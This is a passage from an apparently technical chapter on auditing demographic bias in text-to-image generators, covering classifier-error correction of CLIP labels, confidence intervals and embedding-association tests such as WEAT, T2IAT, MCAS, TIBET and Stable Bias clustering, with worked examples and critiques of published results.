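To test whether people notice such differences, Lu and colleagues showed 29 participants nine real images and nine from each of two generators for each of 20 classes. The participants chose the generator that better matched the diversity of the real images. The majority's choices had a correlation of 1.0 with R-SaD, compared with 0.60 for RA-CLIPScore, 0.50 for FID and 0.21 for HCS. But Lu and colleagues had picked classes with clear spatial biases and paired a generator with a high R-SaD against one with a lower value. The result is good evidence that people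 can see the large differences R-SaD measures, but it doesn't show that their choices would match R-SaD on ordinary classes. Even on the selected classes, agreement among the participants was only 73 percent.

### Direction, cause and harm

In simple cases, the mean difference shows the direction of a difference measured by SaD, but PaD has no equivalent. A high divergence for women and glasses can mean that the generator puts glasses on too many women or too few. To find out which, the auditor has to look at the underlying shares, as in the example with 18 and 2 percent, or at the pictures.

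The cause is harder to find. With 200 steps, the latent diffusion model produced higher scores for earrings and necklaces, and its worst attributes also included young, woman, makeup and wavy hair. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra steps add small details such as jewellery, which could explain the other attributes. Equally, the model could be producing more young women, who then wear more jewellery. Lu and colleagues found that baldness contributed most to the divergence and also got worse with more steps, and neither explanation accounts for this well. Comparing earring scores only among pictures of women would test the second explanation. If the scores still rise with the number of steps, a larger share of women can't be the whole explanation.

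The size of a divergence also does not measure harm. Suppose people in wheelchairs appear in 1 percent of the real photographs and 0.1 percent of the generated ones. The KL divergence, with the real images first, is 0.014. If blue shirts fall from 50 percent to 42 percent, it is 0.013. The divergences are nearly equal, although the share of people in wheelchairs fell by 90 percent and the share of blue shirts by only 16 percent. For small groups, an auditor should report the relative change in their share alongside the divergence.

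## Estimating group shares from CLIP labels

To estimate group shares, the auditor labels each image by zero-shot classification and divides the number of images with each label by the total. If CLIP labels 30 of 100 pictures of engineers as women, the measured share of women is 30 percent.

A group's estimated share can be badly wrong even when nearly all the labels are right. Suppose a generator produces 100 images of women and 900 of men, and a classifier labels 95 percent of each group correctly. It labels 95 of the women as women, but also 45 of the men. The measured share of women is 14 percent instead of 10, because the same error rate applies to many more men than women.

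### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a_w$ the proportion of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and $a_m$ the same proportion for men. The measured share $s$ is then, on average,

$$
s = p\,a_w+(1-p)(1-a_m)
$$

The first term is the women labelled as women and the second is the men labelled as women. Solving for $p$ gives

$$
p=\frac{s-(1-a_m)}{a_w+a_m-1}
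$$

The numerator subtracts the share of women that the classifier would find in a set containing only men. The denominator corrects the scale, because as the true share goes from 0 to 1, the measured share only goes from $1-a_m$ to $a_w$, a range of length $a_w+a_m-1$.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) introduced this correction for image generators under the name CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests, and uses it to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers.

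If a classifier is right for a share $a_w$ of women and $a_m$ of men, its errors cancel when the true share of women is $(1-a_m)/(2-a_w-a_m)$. The measured share is too high below that point and too low above it, so two good classifiers can err in opposite directions on the same generator. Teo and colleagues had people label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, and 64.2 percent were women. A network trained to recognise gender correctly classified 94.7 percent of the women and 98.3 percent of the men. Its errors cancel at 24 percent, well below the true share, so its estimate of 61.0 percent was too low. CLIP correctly classified 99.8 percent of the women and 97.5 percent of the men. Its errors cancel at 93 percent, above the true share, so its estimate of 65.3 percent was too high. Correcting for these errors brought the two estimates to 63.8 and 64.5 percent.

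The correction matters more for attributes that are harder to label. In another test, Teo and colleagues drew a sample of CelebA photographs in which 90 percent were labelled as young. A classifier that was right for 75 percent of the young people and 85 percent of the others gave an estimate of 69.0 percent young, and the correction raised this to 90.5 percent. This was an easy test for the correction because the classifier's accuracies came from photographs in the same collection.

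If the classifier is equally accurate on two generators, the formula for $s$ gives

$$
s_1-s_2=(a_w+a_m-1)(p_1-p_2)
$$

With CLIP's accuracies for gender, the measured difference is 97 percent of the true one, so most of the labelling error cancels, as it does in a comparison with training images. Most of the error would also be the same before and after a generator is made fairer. Teo and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that their findings cast doubt on earlier reports of fairer generators because some of the reported improvements were smaller than the measurement error. When they re-examined one such method, they found that it reduced the larger gender group's share by 4.7 points before they corrected for labelling error and by 4.8 points afterward.

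### Four prompts for Stable Diffusion

Teo and colleagues also tested the correction on Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier. Every prompt began "A photo with the face of" and ended with a gender-neutral phrase. Stable Diffusion produced both colour and black-and-white pictures, so they converted the images to greyscale. They then used CLIP to compare each image with "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male".

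For "an individual", the hand-labelled share of women was 0.186 and CLIP's estimate was 0.203. With the stated accuracies, the correction is

$$
\frac{0.203-0.025}{0.998+0.975-1}=\frac{0.178}{0.973}\approx 0.183
$$

The paper gives 0.187. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values give only 0.184. Substituting CLIP's accuracies on the generated images, which the supplement lists as 1.0 and 0.98 for this prompt, does give 0.187. But according to the paper, the accuracies used came from real portraits, and the same substitution doesn't reproduce the results for two of the other prompts. The last column below shows the formula's results for the published figures.

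| End of the prompt | Women, hand labels | CLIP's estimate | Corrected, as published | Corrected, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The correction works either way. CLIP's raw estimates miss the hand-labelled shares by 1.4 points on average, and the recalculated ones miss by 0.3.

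The wording of the prompt affects the estimated group shares far more than CLIP's errors do. Changing "one person" to "a person" raised the share of women from 22.6 to 54.8 percent, an increase more than 20 times as large as CLIP's error for either prompt. When Teo and colleagues started both prompts from the same random noise, the gender sometimes changed while the pose stayed the same. Prompts that contained the word "person" also produced a higher share of smiling faces.

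Stable Diffusion's estimated shares of men and women were close to equal for the prompt "a person", but "an individual" gave more than four men for every woman. Neither prompt is the correct one, so a single figure for the generator's "default" share of women is not very informative, and it would be better to report the range over several neutral wordings.

### Do the accuracies carry over?

The correction requires CLIP's accuracy on the generated images, which the auditor doesn't know without labelling some of them. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, and assumed it would be the same on Stable Diffusion's images. They then checked this assumption against their hand-labelled images. On the four prompts, CLIP was right for 99 to 100 percent of the generated women and 97 to 98 percent of the generated men, compared with 99.8 and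 97.5 percent in the real portraits. A half-point difference in accuracy for men changes the corrected share by at most about half a point, so the assumption held well here.

These images were close-up faces, much like the portraits. Four people labelled each one and could choose "unidentifiable". Teo and colleagues discarded the images that most labellers put in this category, about 1 percent of those from Stable Diffusion. This removed the most difficult cases, which a real audit has to handle. Many audits also use pictures that look less like portraits, such as construction workers in helmets.

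Suppose 10 percent of the construction workers are women, and CLIP labels all of them correctly but also labels 8 percent of the men in helmets as women, compared with 2.5 percent of men in portraits. The measured share of women will be 17.2 percent. Correcting it with the portrait accuracies lowers it to 15.1 percent, which leaves most of the error. The safest approach is to label a random sample of the audit's own images by hand.

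The calibration images, which have both hand labels and CLIP labels, don't need to have the same share of women as the audited images. Lee and colleagues show that the correction only requires CLIP's accuracy for each group to be the same in both sets. Some simpler methods, such as subtracting CLIP's net error on the calibration set, also require the shares to match, because the net error changes with the share of women. Given CLIP's accuracy for each group, the net error is 1.2 points when there are as many women as men and 2.0 points when 18.6 percent are women.

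An overall accuracy figure is enough to limit the possible error in a group's measured share. The measured share can differ from the true one by at most the proportion of images with wrong labels, and it differs by that much only if every mistake goes in the same direction. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 generated images, used the face-analysis tool DeepFace, which labelled 76.4 percent of them as men. One author checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, a check the audit acknowledges is limited. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, but even then at least 62 percent of the images would show men, which is still a majority.

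Accuracy can also vary with things other than the group. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used an attractiveness classifier that was wrong for 23 percent of female faces and 9 percent of male ones. It found a gap of 13.9 percentage points between angry and neutral faces. As the paper points out, unequal errors for men and women can't explain this gap by themselves, because the classifier would also have to make different errors on angry and neutral faces. An auditor who compares two prompts should therefore check the labels for both.

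### How wide the interval should be

Any share estimated from a sample needs a confidence interval. For each prompt, Teo and colleagues drew 30 batches of 400 images, computed the share in each batch, and used the mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{30}$ as the interval, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the 30 shares. They then applied the correction to both ends of the interval. For "an individual", this moved the interval for CLIP's estimate from 19.8–20.8 percent to 18.2–19.2 percent.

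These intervals are far too narrow to describe the generator. Thirty batches of 400 make 12,000 draws, but the labelled set holds only about 2,000 images for all four prompts, or roughly 500 each. On average, each image was drawn 24 times, and drawing it again reveals nothing new about what Stable Diffusion produces. A plain binomial interval for 500 images is

$$
0.203\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.203\times0.797}{500}}=0.203\pm0.035
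$$

or 16.8 to 23.8 percent, seven times as wide as the published one. With the correction, it runs from 14.7 to 21.9 percent.

The supplement reports that, in a test with a true share of one half, the shares of batches of 400 photographs had a standard deviation of 0.0164. This is another reason for caution, because independent images would give 0.025, and 0.0164 would be expected from batches of more than 900. According to the supplement, the paper's formula for the standard deviation also gives 0.0164, but with the stated inputs it gives 0.026. The formula adds a term that it should subtract, though the published intervals don't depend on the formula.

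Teo and colleagues report that their corrected intervals for Stable Diffusion always contain the hand-labelled share. But that share comes from the same images, so this shows only that the correction removes most of CLIP's labelling error, not that the intervals contain the share the generator would produce over many new images. With 500 images per prompt, the difference between "one person" and "a person" is about 11 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 4-point difference between "an individual" and "one person" could easily be chance.

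The published intervals also treat CLIP's accuracies as known exactly. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty from the calibration images. With $n$ generated images, and $k_w$ women and $k_m$ men in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$
\frac{1}{(a_w+a_m-1)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2a_m(1-a_m)}{k_m}+\frac{p^2a_w(1-a_w)}{k_w}\right]
$$

For "an individual", a calibration set of 200 women and 200 men would widen the interval from ±3.6 to ±4.1 points. Generating more images would shrink only the first term, so the interval could not narrow below about ±1.8 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals from the raw share almost never contained the true value, except at a few shares where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

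The formula also shows where hand labels are most useful. For "an individual", most of the calibration uncertainty comes from the men, because they are more numerous and CLIP makes more mistakes on them. Under the rule that Lee and colleagues derive, an auditor would label about 14 men for every woman. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample of both groups first, because the auditor has to estimate the error rates before using the rule.

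An auditor with a budget for 400 hand labels could also count the women among 400 generated images without using CLIP. At a true share of 18 percent, this gives an interval of ±3.8 points. Using the same labels to calibrate CLIP and then running it on a very large number of images gives about ±1.4 points. CLIP is worth using here, but its advantage disappears as its accuracy falls. If a classifier is right for 85 percent of each of two groups, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that counting by hand is more precise at every possible share. CLIP may still save work if the same calibration serves many prompts or generators, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that such reuse is possible only if the accuracies stay the same.

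The correction can also produce impossible results. If CLIP labels 1 percent of the pictures for "mechanic" as women, the formula with the portrait accuracies gives a share of −1.5 percent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same problem with corrected error rates for language models. One of its accuracies rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it were negative. A negative share means that chance affected the result or that the accuracies are wrong for these images. The auditor should report the negative share and explain this, because replacing it with zero would hide the problem. A larger calibration set reduces the role of chance, but the correction still assumes that accuracies measured on one set apply to another, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses.

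### More than two groups

With several groups, the auditor needs to know which group each mistake goes to. A confusion matrix records this. Each column stands for a true group and gives the proportions of its members that receive each label. Multiplying the matrix by the true shares gives the expected measured shares. Here is an invented example with three groups:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05&0.10\\0.02&0.90&0.15\\0.03&0.05&0.75\end{pmatrix}
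\begin{pmatrix}0.60\\0.10\\0.30\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0.605\\0.147\\0.248\end{pmatrix}
$$

The classifier measures the largest group almost correctly, but it overstates the smallest by nearly half because it gives that label to 15 percent of the third group. To correct the shares, the auditor multiplies the measured ones by the inverse of the matrix:

$$
\mathbf p=C^{-1}\mathbf s
$$

Teo and colleagues give this extension to more than two groups but didn't test it, because they lacked a large enough labelled dataset. It needs many more labels than the two-group version, since two groups require two error rates and six require 30. If the classifier mislabels 5 percent of one group's faces as a particular other group, 200 labelled faces from the first group will estimate that rate only to within about 3 points. If the classifier often confuses two groups, their columns in the matrix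 of error rates are similar, and inverting the matrix greatly magnifies small errors.

CLIP labels race less accurately than gender. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, used FLUX, a text-to-image generator, to make 100 portraits for each of twelve combinations of gender and race, then cropped them to the faces. CLIP labelled gender correctly every time but, choosing from six groups, labelled race correctly 84.8 percent of the time. The classifier trained on the FairFace dataset was also perfect on gender and got 92.8 percent right on race, while DeepFace got 95.7 percent right on gender and 88.4 percent on race.

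Even with an overall accuracy of 85 percent, CLIP labels can make a very biased generator look more diverse than it is. Suppose CLIP labelled 85 percent of the images in each of six racial groups correctly and spread its mistakes evenly over the other five groups. If a generator drew only white people, CLIP would label 15 percent of its images as showing people of other races. Evenly spread mistakes pull the measured shares towards equality.

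CLIP's accuracy on race also depends on how many groups it can choose from. Sambandham and Schön found that FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so they dropped those two groups from their main experiments. When they later tested CLIP for *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* with only white, Black, Asian and Indian faces, its accuracy was 95.3 percent. The images were different, but much of the improvement probably comes from leaving out two difficult groups. The test did not measure how CLIP would label Hispanic or Middle Eastern faces in an ordinary audit.

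Both benchmarks may also overstate CLIP's accuracy, because their "correct" labels are the words in the prompts, and FLUX encodes those prompts partly with CLIP's own text encoder. Checking the labels against human judgements would help to show whether FLUX and CLIP merely associate "Indian" with the same narrow range of appearances.

### Perceived and self-identified groups

It is unclear what it means to label the gender or race of a generated person correctly, whoever does the labelling, because that person doesn't exist and has no identity to report. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, object to the usual practice of assigning groups with a classifier because it relies on physical features alone, which can reinforce stereotypes about what members of a group look like, and because classifiers carry social biases from their training data.

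They propose using the generator's own images of each group as the reference instead. To check whether a generator shows enough women as nurses, one would compare its images for "nurse" with its images for "woman nurse". If $v$ is the smallest acceptable share, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at most $1-v$. Suppose 30 percent of the "nurse" images look exactly like those for "woman nurse" and the rest look completely different. The distance is then 0.7, so the generator meets a minimum of 30 percent.

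This definition avoids an outside classifier, but it relies on the generator's own images to define what a woman looks like. If the prompt "woman nurse" produced only young women with makeup, an older woman among the images for "nurse" would not count as a woman. The distance between two distributions of whole images is also very hard to estimate, so the definition is more useful in theory than in an audit.

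A more practical solution is to define the groups by how viewers perceive the people in the images. The 18.6 percent for "an individual" then means that in 18.6 percent of the images, most labellers saw a woman. An auditor can measure CLIP's accuracy as its agreement with those labellers. Many of the harms that audits investigate also depend on perception, since a picture of an engineer can reinforce a stereotype only through what people see in it.

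Teo and colleagues acknowledge that labellers' cultural backgrounds and biases can affect their labels, and that people whose features depart from traditional ideas of men and women may be mislabelled. A clear majority required at least three of their four labellers to agree, and all four agreed on 99 percent of the Stable Diffusion images. The labellers were sorting close-up faces into two genders, so the same level of agreement can't be assumed for race or for pictures of whole scenes. When labellers disagree, an auditor can report how their votes were split instead of assigning each image to one group.

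The labels also limit what the audit can find. If the only options are "a female" and "a male", CLIP will label no one as non-binary, whatever the generator produces. Adding a third phrase wouldn't solve this, because being non-binary is an identity and has no single appearance. The audit can estimate how many people look like women or men to its labellers, but not how many are non-binary.

The difference between perception and identity matters most when the reference is a census or labour survey, in which people usually report their own gender and race. Someone who identifies as Hispanic may look white to most viewers, so even perfect labels of perceived race would not match the census figures. Where possible, the auditor should compare the generated images with photographs of real people in the same occupation and have the same labellers judge both. Otherwise, the auditor should write "perceived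 as women" when referring to perceived gender, and treat small differences from official statistics with caution.

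## Testing for stereotyped associations by comparing embeddings

Measuring each group's share of the people in generated images requires a label for every person, which is a problem when an image shows a crowd, a blurred figure or nobody. An auditor can instead compare embeddings of whole images, for example to test whether the embeddings of images generated for "a person focusing on career" are closer to those of images of men than to those of images of women. The same method can test associations that don't involve groups of people, such as whether a generator makes flowers look more pleasant than insects.

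### From reaction times to cosines

The idea comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, published in 1998, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If they are faster when "career" goes with "male" than when it goes with "female", psychologists take this as a sign of an implicit association. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a target word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, such as male and female words, the association is

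$$
s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)
$$

If "programmer" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, its association score is 0.05, which leans male. To compare two sets of target words, such as career and family words, the test takes the difference between the sets' average scores and divides it by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is an effect size, Cohen's $d$. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 or more large.

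### T2IAT

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, applied this test to generated images. For each concept, they give the generator a neutral prompt and two versions that add an attribute. With "a person focusing on career", the added versions replace "person" with words such as "man" and "woman". CLIP's image encoder embeds all the pictures. Let $\mathcal{G}(X)$ be the images from the neutral prompts for a concept $X$, and let $X^A$ and $X^B$ be the prompts with the attributes added. The association of one neutral image $x$ is

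$$
\text{Asc}(x,X^A,X^B)=\underset{a\in\mathcal{G}(X^A)}{\text{mean}}\cos(x,a)-\underset{b\in\mathcal{G}(X^B)}{\text{mean}}\cos(x,b)
$$

and the difference between two concepts is

$$
S=\underset{x\in\mathcal{G}(X)}{\text{mean}}\,\text{Asc}(x,X^A,X^B)-\underset{y\in\mathcal{G}(Y)}{\text{mean}}\,\text{Asc}(y,Y^A,Y^B)
$$

Here is an invented example with three neutral images for each concept.

| Neutral image | Mean cosine with "man" images | Mean cosine with "woman" images | Association |
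|---|---|---|---|
| Career 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Career 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Career 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Family 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Family 2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Family 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

The career images average 0.04 and the family images −0.01, so $S$ is 0.05. The standard deviation within each group is 0.02, which gives a very large effect size of 2.5.

A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. It pools the images of both concepts, splits them at random into two equal halves and computes the difference again. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Six images can be split equally in 20 ways, and only two of these reach 0.05: the real split and the same split with its halves swapped. The p-value is therefore 0.10, so even an effect size of 2.5 is weak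 evidence with so few images.

Wang and colleagues ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten images per prompt and hundreds per concept. They computed each p-value by shuffling the prompts 1,000 times.

| Concepts | Attributes | $S$ | $d$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.53 | 0.118 |
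| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.025 | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.003 | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.026 | 0.64 | below 0.001 |

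The generator linked flowers with pleasantness, as people do, and careers with men. It also linked straight people with pleasantness more strongly than it did gay people. The skin-tone result goes against the usual stereotype, because images of light-skinned people were closer to the unpleasant images. But a cautious auditor running eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006 for each, and the skin-tone result doesn't meet that threshold.

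Three students also looked at 20 neutral images per concept and judged which attribute each image fitted better. The machine and human scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.55, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the method. However, T2IAT apparently missed a gender difference between science and arts that was obvious to the students. They found 75 percent of the science images closer to "male", compared with 30 percent of the arts images. This gap is about three standard errors, but T2IAT found no significant difference. For careers and family, the students saw a smaller gap, with 75 percent of careers images and 40 percent of family images closer to "male", and T2IAT found a clear difference. The science and arts scores also varied much more than the others. Dividing $S$ by $d$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for science and arts, compared with 0.04 for careers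 and family.

A separate test of occupations used 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine images for each. Programmers and pharmacists leaned male, while librarians, elementary school teachers, announcers and chemists leaned female. Wang and colleagues then computed the same association from CLIP's text embeddings to see whether the generator amplifies a stereotype already in the text. For "computer programmer", the association was −0.004 in the text and 0.019 in the images. The change of sign is interesting, but the sizes aren't comparable because CLIP's text and image embeddings have different spreads. If "man" and "woman" prompts lie closer together than pictures of men and women do, the text score will be closer to zero even if the stereotype is equally strong.

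### A score of zero does not mean balance

It is natural to read an association of zero as a sign that a concept leans towards neither group. This is only true if the images of the two groups are equally varied. Let $\bar a$ be the average embedding of the "man" images and $\bar b$ that of the "woman" images. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the association of a neutral image is simply $x\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$. Suppose a share $q$ of the neutral images look just like the "man" images and the rest look just like the "woman" images. The average association is then

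$$
q\,(\bar a\cdot\bar a-\bar a\cdot\bar b)+(1-q)\,(\bar a\cdot\bar b-\bar b\cdot\bar b)
$$

The term $\bar a\cdot\bar a$ is the average similarity between two "man" images, and $\bar b\cdot\bar b$ is the same for "woman" images. Suppose these are 0.70 and 0.76, because the generator draws women in a narrower range of ways. Suppose also that the average similarity between a "man" image and a "woman" image is 0.66. If the neutral images show only men, the score is 0.04. If they show only women, it is −0.10. An even split gives −0.03, which is as large in magnitude as most of the differences in the table above. A score of zero means 71 percent of the neutral images show men.

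An auditor can correct for this by scoring the "man" and "woman" images. Their scores, 0.04 and −0.10, are the two ends of the scale, and an even split lies halfway between them. Comparing two concepts, as T2IAT does, removes the problem only if the scale has the same ends for both concepts.

### The Multimodal Composite Association Score

In *Multimodal Composite Association Score*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) add up four WEAT scores to get a total they call MCAS. Each score compares targets, such as occupations, with gender attributes, and the targets and attributes can each be images or text.

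| Component | What represents the target | What represents gender |
|---|---|---|
| Image–image | Generated images | Generated images of men and women |
| Image–text prompt | The prompt | Generated images of men and women |
| Image–text attribute | Generated images | Words such as "he" and "sister" |
| Text–text | The prompt | Words such as "he" and "sister" |

A positive total means an association with men. Only two of the four components use the pictures of the target. If a generator switched from drawing only male chief executives to drawing only female ones, the other two would stay the same. The text–text component measures CLIP's text encoder and involves no generated images. The sum can therefore indicate a bias that the pictures don't show, or fail to reflect one that they do, so the image–image component is more useful for auditing the output.

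Mandal and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on 28 targets that earlier research had linked to men or women, with 20 images each. The scores mostly followed the stereotypes. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024), a follow-up that averaged scores over several CLIP encoders, reports 0.08 for chief executives and −0.13 for housekeepers with DALL-E 2. Small scores are less dependable. For example, DALL-E 2's score for the lathe leaned towards women in the first paper and towards men in the second.

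The first paper tentatively suggests that Stable Diffusion is more biased than DALL-E 2, but this conclusion rests partly on an apparent misprint. The paper gives an average of −0.98 for Stable Diffusion's female-associated occupations. The correct figure must be about −0.08, because the male-associated occupations average 0.04 and all occupations together average −0.02. The error carries over into the average for all female-associated targets, which should be about −0.08 instead of −0.30, very close to DALL-E 2's −0.07. In the second paper's results, the average absolute score is 0.068 for DALL-E 2 and 0.062 for Stable Diffusion. Neither set of MCAS scores is much reason to call one generator more biased than the other.

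*Generated Bias* also tries to find out where in the generator the bias arises. "Diffusion bias" is the difference between the absolute values of the image–image and text–text scores. If the text leans male by 0.02 and the images lean female by 0.02, this difference is zero, although the generator has reversed the association. "Bias amplification" divides the two mixed components by twice the text–text score:

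$$
\alpha=\left|\frac{\text{image–text prompt}+\text{image–text attribute}}{2\times\text{text–text}}\right|
$$

Mandal and colleagues report an average amplification ($\alpha$) of about 10 for female-associated targets, with a maximum of 26 for gymnastics. But the MCAS for gymnastics is only −0.06, so an $\alpha$ of 26 implies a text–text score very close to zero. Dividing by a score that small makes almost any association look hugely amplified. The two generators' $\alpha$ values for gymnastics are also nearly identical, 26.06 and 26.02, probably because both are calculated by dividing by the same text–text score.

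*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) takes a similar approach, comparing neutral prompts with feminine and masculine versions in the prompt embeddings, during denoising and in the finished images. It finds the same trend in three versions of Stable Diffusion with different text encoders, and concludes that the bias originates in the text embedding. The result fits that explanation but doesn't rule out later stages adding bias in the same direction.

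### TIBET's concept association score

T2IAT and MCAS both need someone to choose the attributes. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) instead uses GPT-3 to propose kinds of bias that might affect a prompt and to write several altered prompts for each kind. For the prompt "a philosopher", one kind is culture, and the altered prompts include "a Native American philosopher". The generator makes 48 images for each prompt. In the CLIP version of the method, the concept association score (CAS) of an altered prompt is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of one image from the original prompt and one from the altered prompt.

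If the originals are equally close to every alternative, the method treats them as unbiased. It measures the spread of the $K$ scores by their mean absolute deviation:

$$
\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{CAS}_i-\overline{\text{CAS}}\right|
$$

It then divides this by the value for the most uneven case possible, in which one score is 1 and the rest are 0.

The method can cover any prompt, but the CLIP version doesn't work well. Chinchure and colleagues asked ten people per prompt to rate how strongly the images showed various social biases. The rank correlation between these ratings and the CLIP-based MAD was only 0.07. A second version, which asks a vision-language model questions about each image and compares the answers, reached 0.51.

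Part of the reason may be that some alternatives change much more of the picture than others. Suppose every image for "a philosopher" shows a man, and the cosines are 0.80 with the male alternative and 0.76 with the female one. The MAD is 0.02, or 0.04 after division by the maximum of 0.5. Suppose also that the cosines for four cultures are 0.82, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66, because the generator changes the clothes and setting along with the person. Their MAD is 0.04, or 0.11 after division by the maximum of 0.375. Culture would then rank as the far stronger bias, even though every image shows a man. An auditor can more safely use this score to compare two generators on the same prompts than to rank different kinds of bias.

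### Clusters and entropy in "Stable Bias"

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, avoid labelling people by using an algorithm to group images with similar embeddings. To form these clusters, they generated 2,040 images with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, from 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They then generated portraits for 146 professions, with no gender or ethnicity in the prompt, and assigned each portrait to a cluster.

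They measured diversity by entropy. If $p_k$ is the proportion of images in cluster $k$, then

$$
H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k
$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when all the images fall into one cluster, to a maximum of 3.58, when the images are spread evenly across 12 clusters. The table gives the results for 12 clusters, using embeddings from CLIP and from a version of BLIP that answers questions about images.

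| Generator | Identity prompts, BLIP | Identity prompts, CLIP | Professions, BLIP | Professions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.43 | 3.08 | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 1.36 | 1.95 |

All three generators could produce a wide range of people when the prompt asked for them. They produced a much narrower range for professions, and DALL-E 2's was the narrowest with either encoder. The entropy of DALL-E 2's profession images was lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4's by 0.94 with BLIP but only 0.49 with CLIP. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to $2^H$ equally full clusters, so DALL-E 2's profession images filled the equivalent of 2.6 clusters with BLIP and 3.9 with CLIP.

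Luccioni and colleagues preferred BLIP because they could embed an image together with a question about the person's appearance, which focused the embedding on the person. BLIP also kept images from the same identity prompt together better than CLIP did. CLIP's entropies were higher, probably because its embeddings also reflect the workplace, so portraits of similar men in different settings fall into different clusters and make the images look more diverse.

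Luccioni and colleagues checked which identity prompts the images in each cluster came from to see which people were missing, since entropy doesn't show this. When they used BLIP, 74 percent of DALL-E 2's profession images fell into a cluster made up mostly of images for "man" with "White", "Caucasian" or no stated ethnicity, compared with 47 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A cluster of mostly Black and multiracial people, about half of them from "woman" prompts, received 0.1 percent of DALL-E 2's images.

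They also compared 24 clusters with labour statistics. In the middle fifth of professions, ranked by their share of women, 47 percent of workers are women. The clusters that prominently featured "woman" received 32 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6 percent of those from DALL-E 2. These clusters also contain images from other prompts, and some women fall into other clusters, so the figures are not the share of women in the images. But cluster boundaries alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as DALL-E 2's.

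The clusters also partly reflect the generators' styles. In the 12-cluster version, one cluster contained no images from DALL-E 2, and 69 percent of the images in another came from DALL-E 2. A generator whose style keeps its images out of some clusters can get a lower entropy without showing a narrower range of people. Clustering each generator's identity images separately would help check for this effect.

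### IMPLICIT-Bench

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, compared each neutral image with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped version of the same scene. For example, "a person sprinting on a track field" becomes "a Black person" in the stereotyped prompt and "a White person" in the anti-stereotyped one. They took the stereotypes from two collections of human-written sentences and generated three images per prompt with Qwen-Image, using the same random seeds for all three prompts. The CLIP lean is positive if the neutral image is more similar to the stereotyped version than to the anti-stereotyped one.

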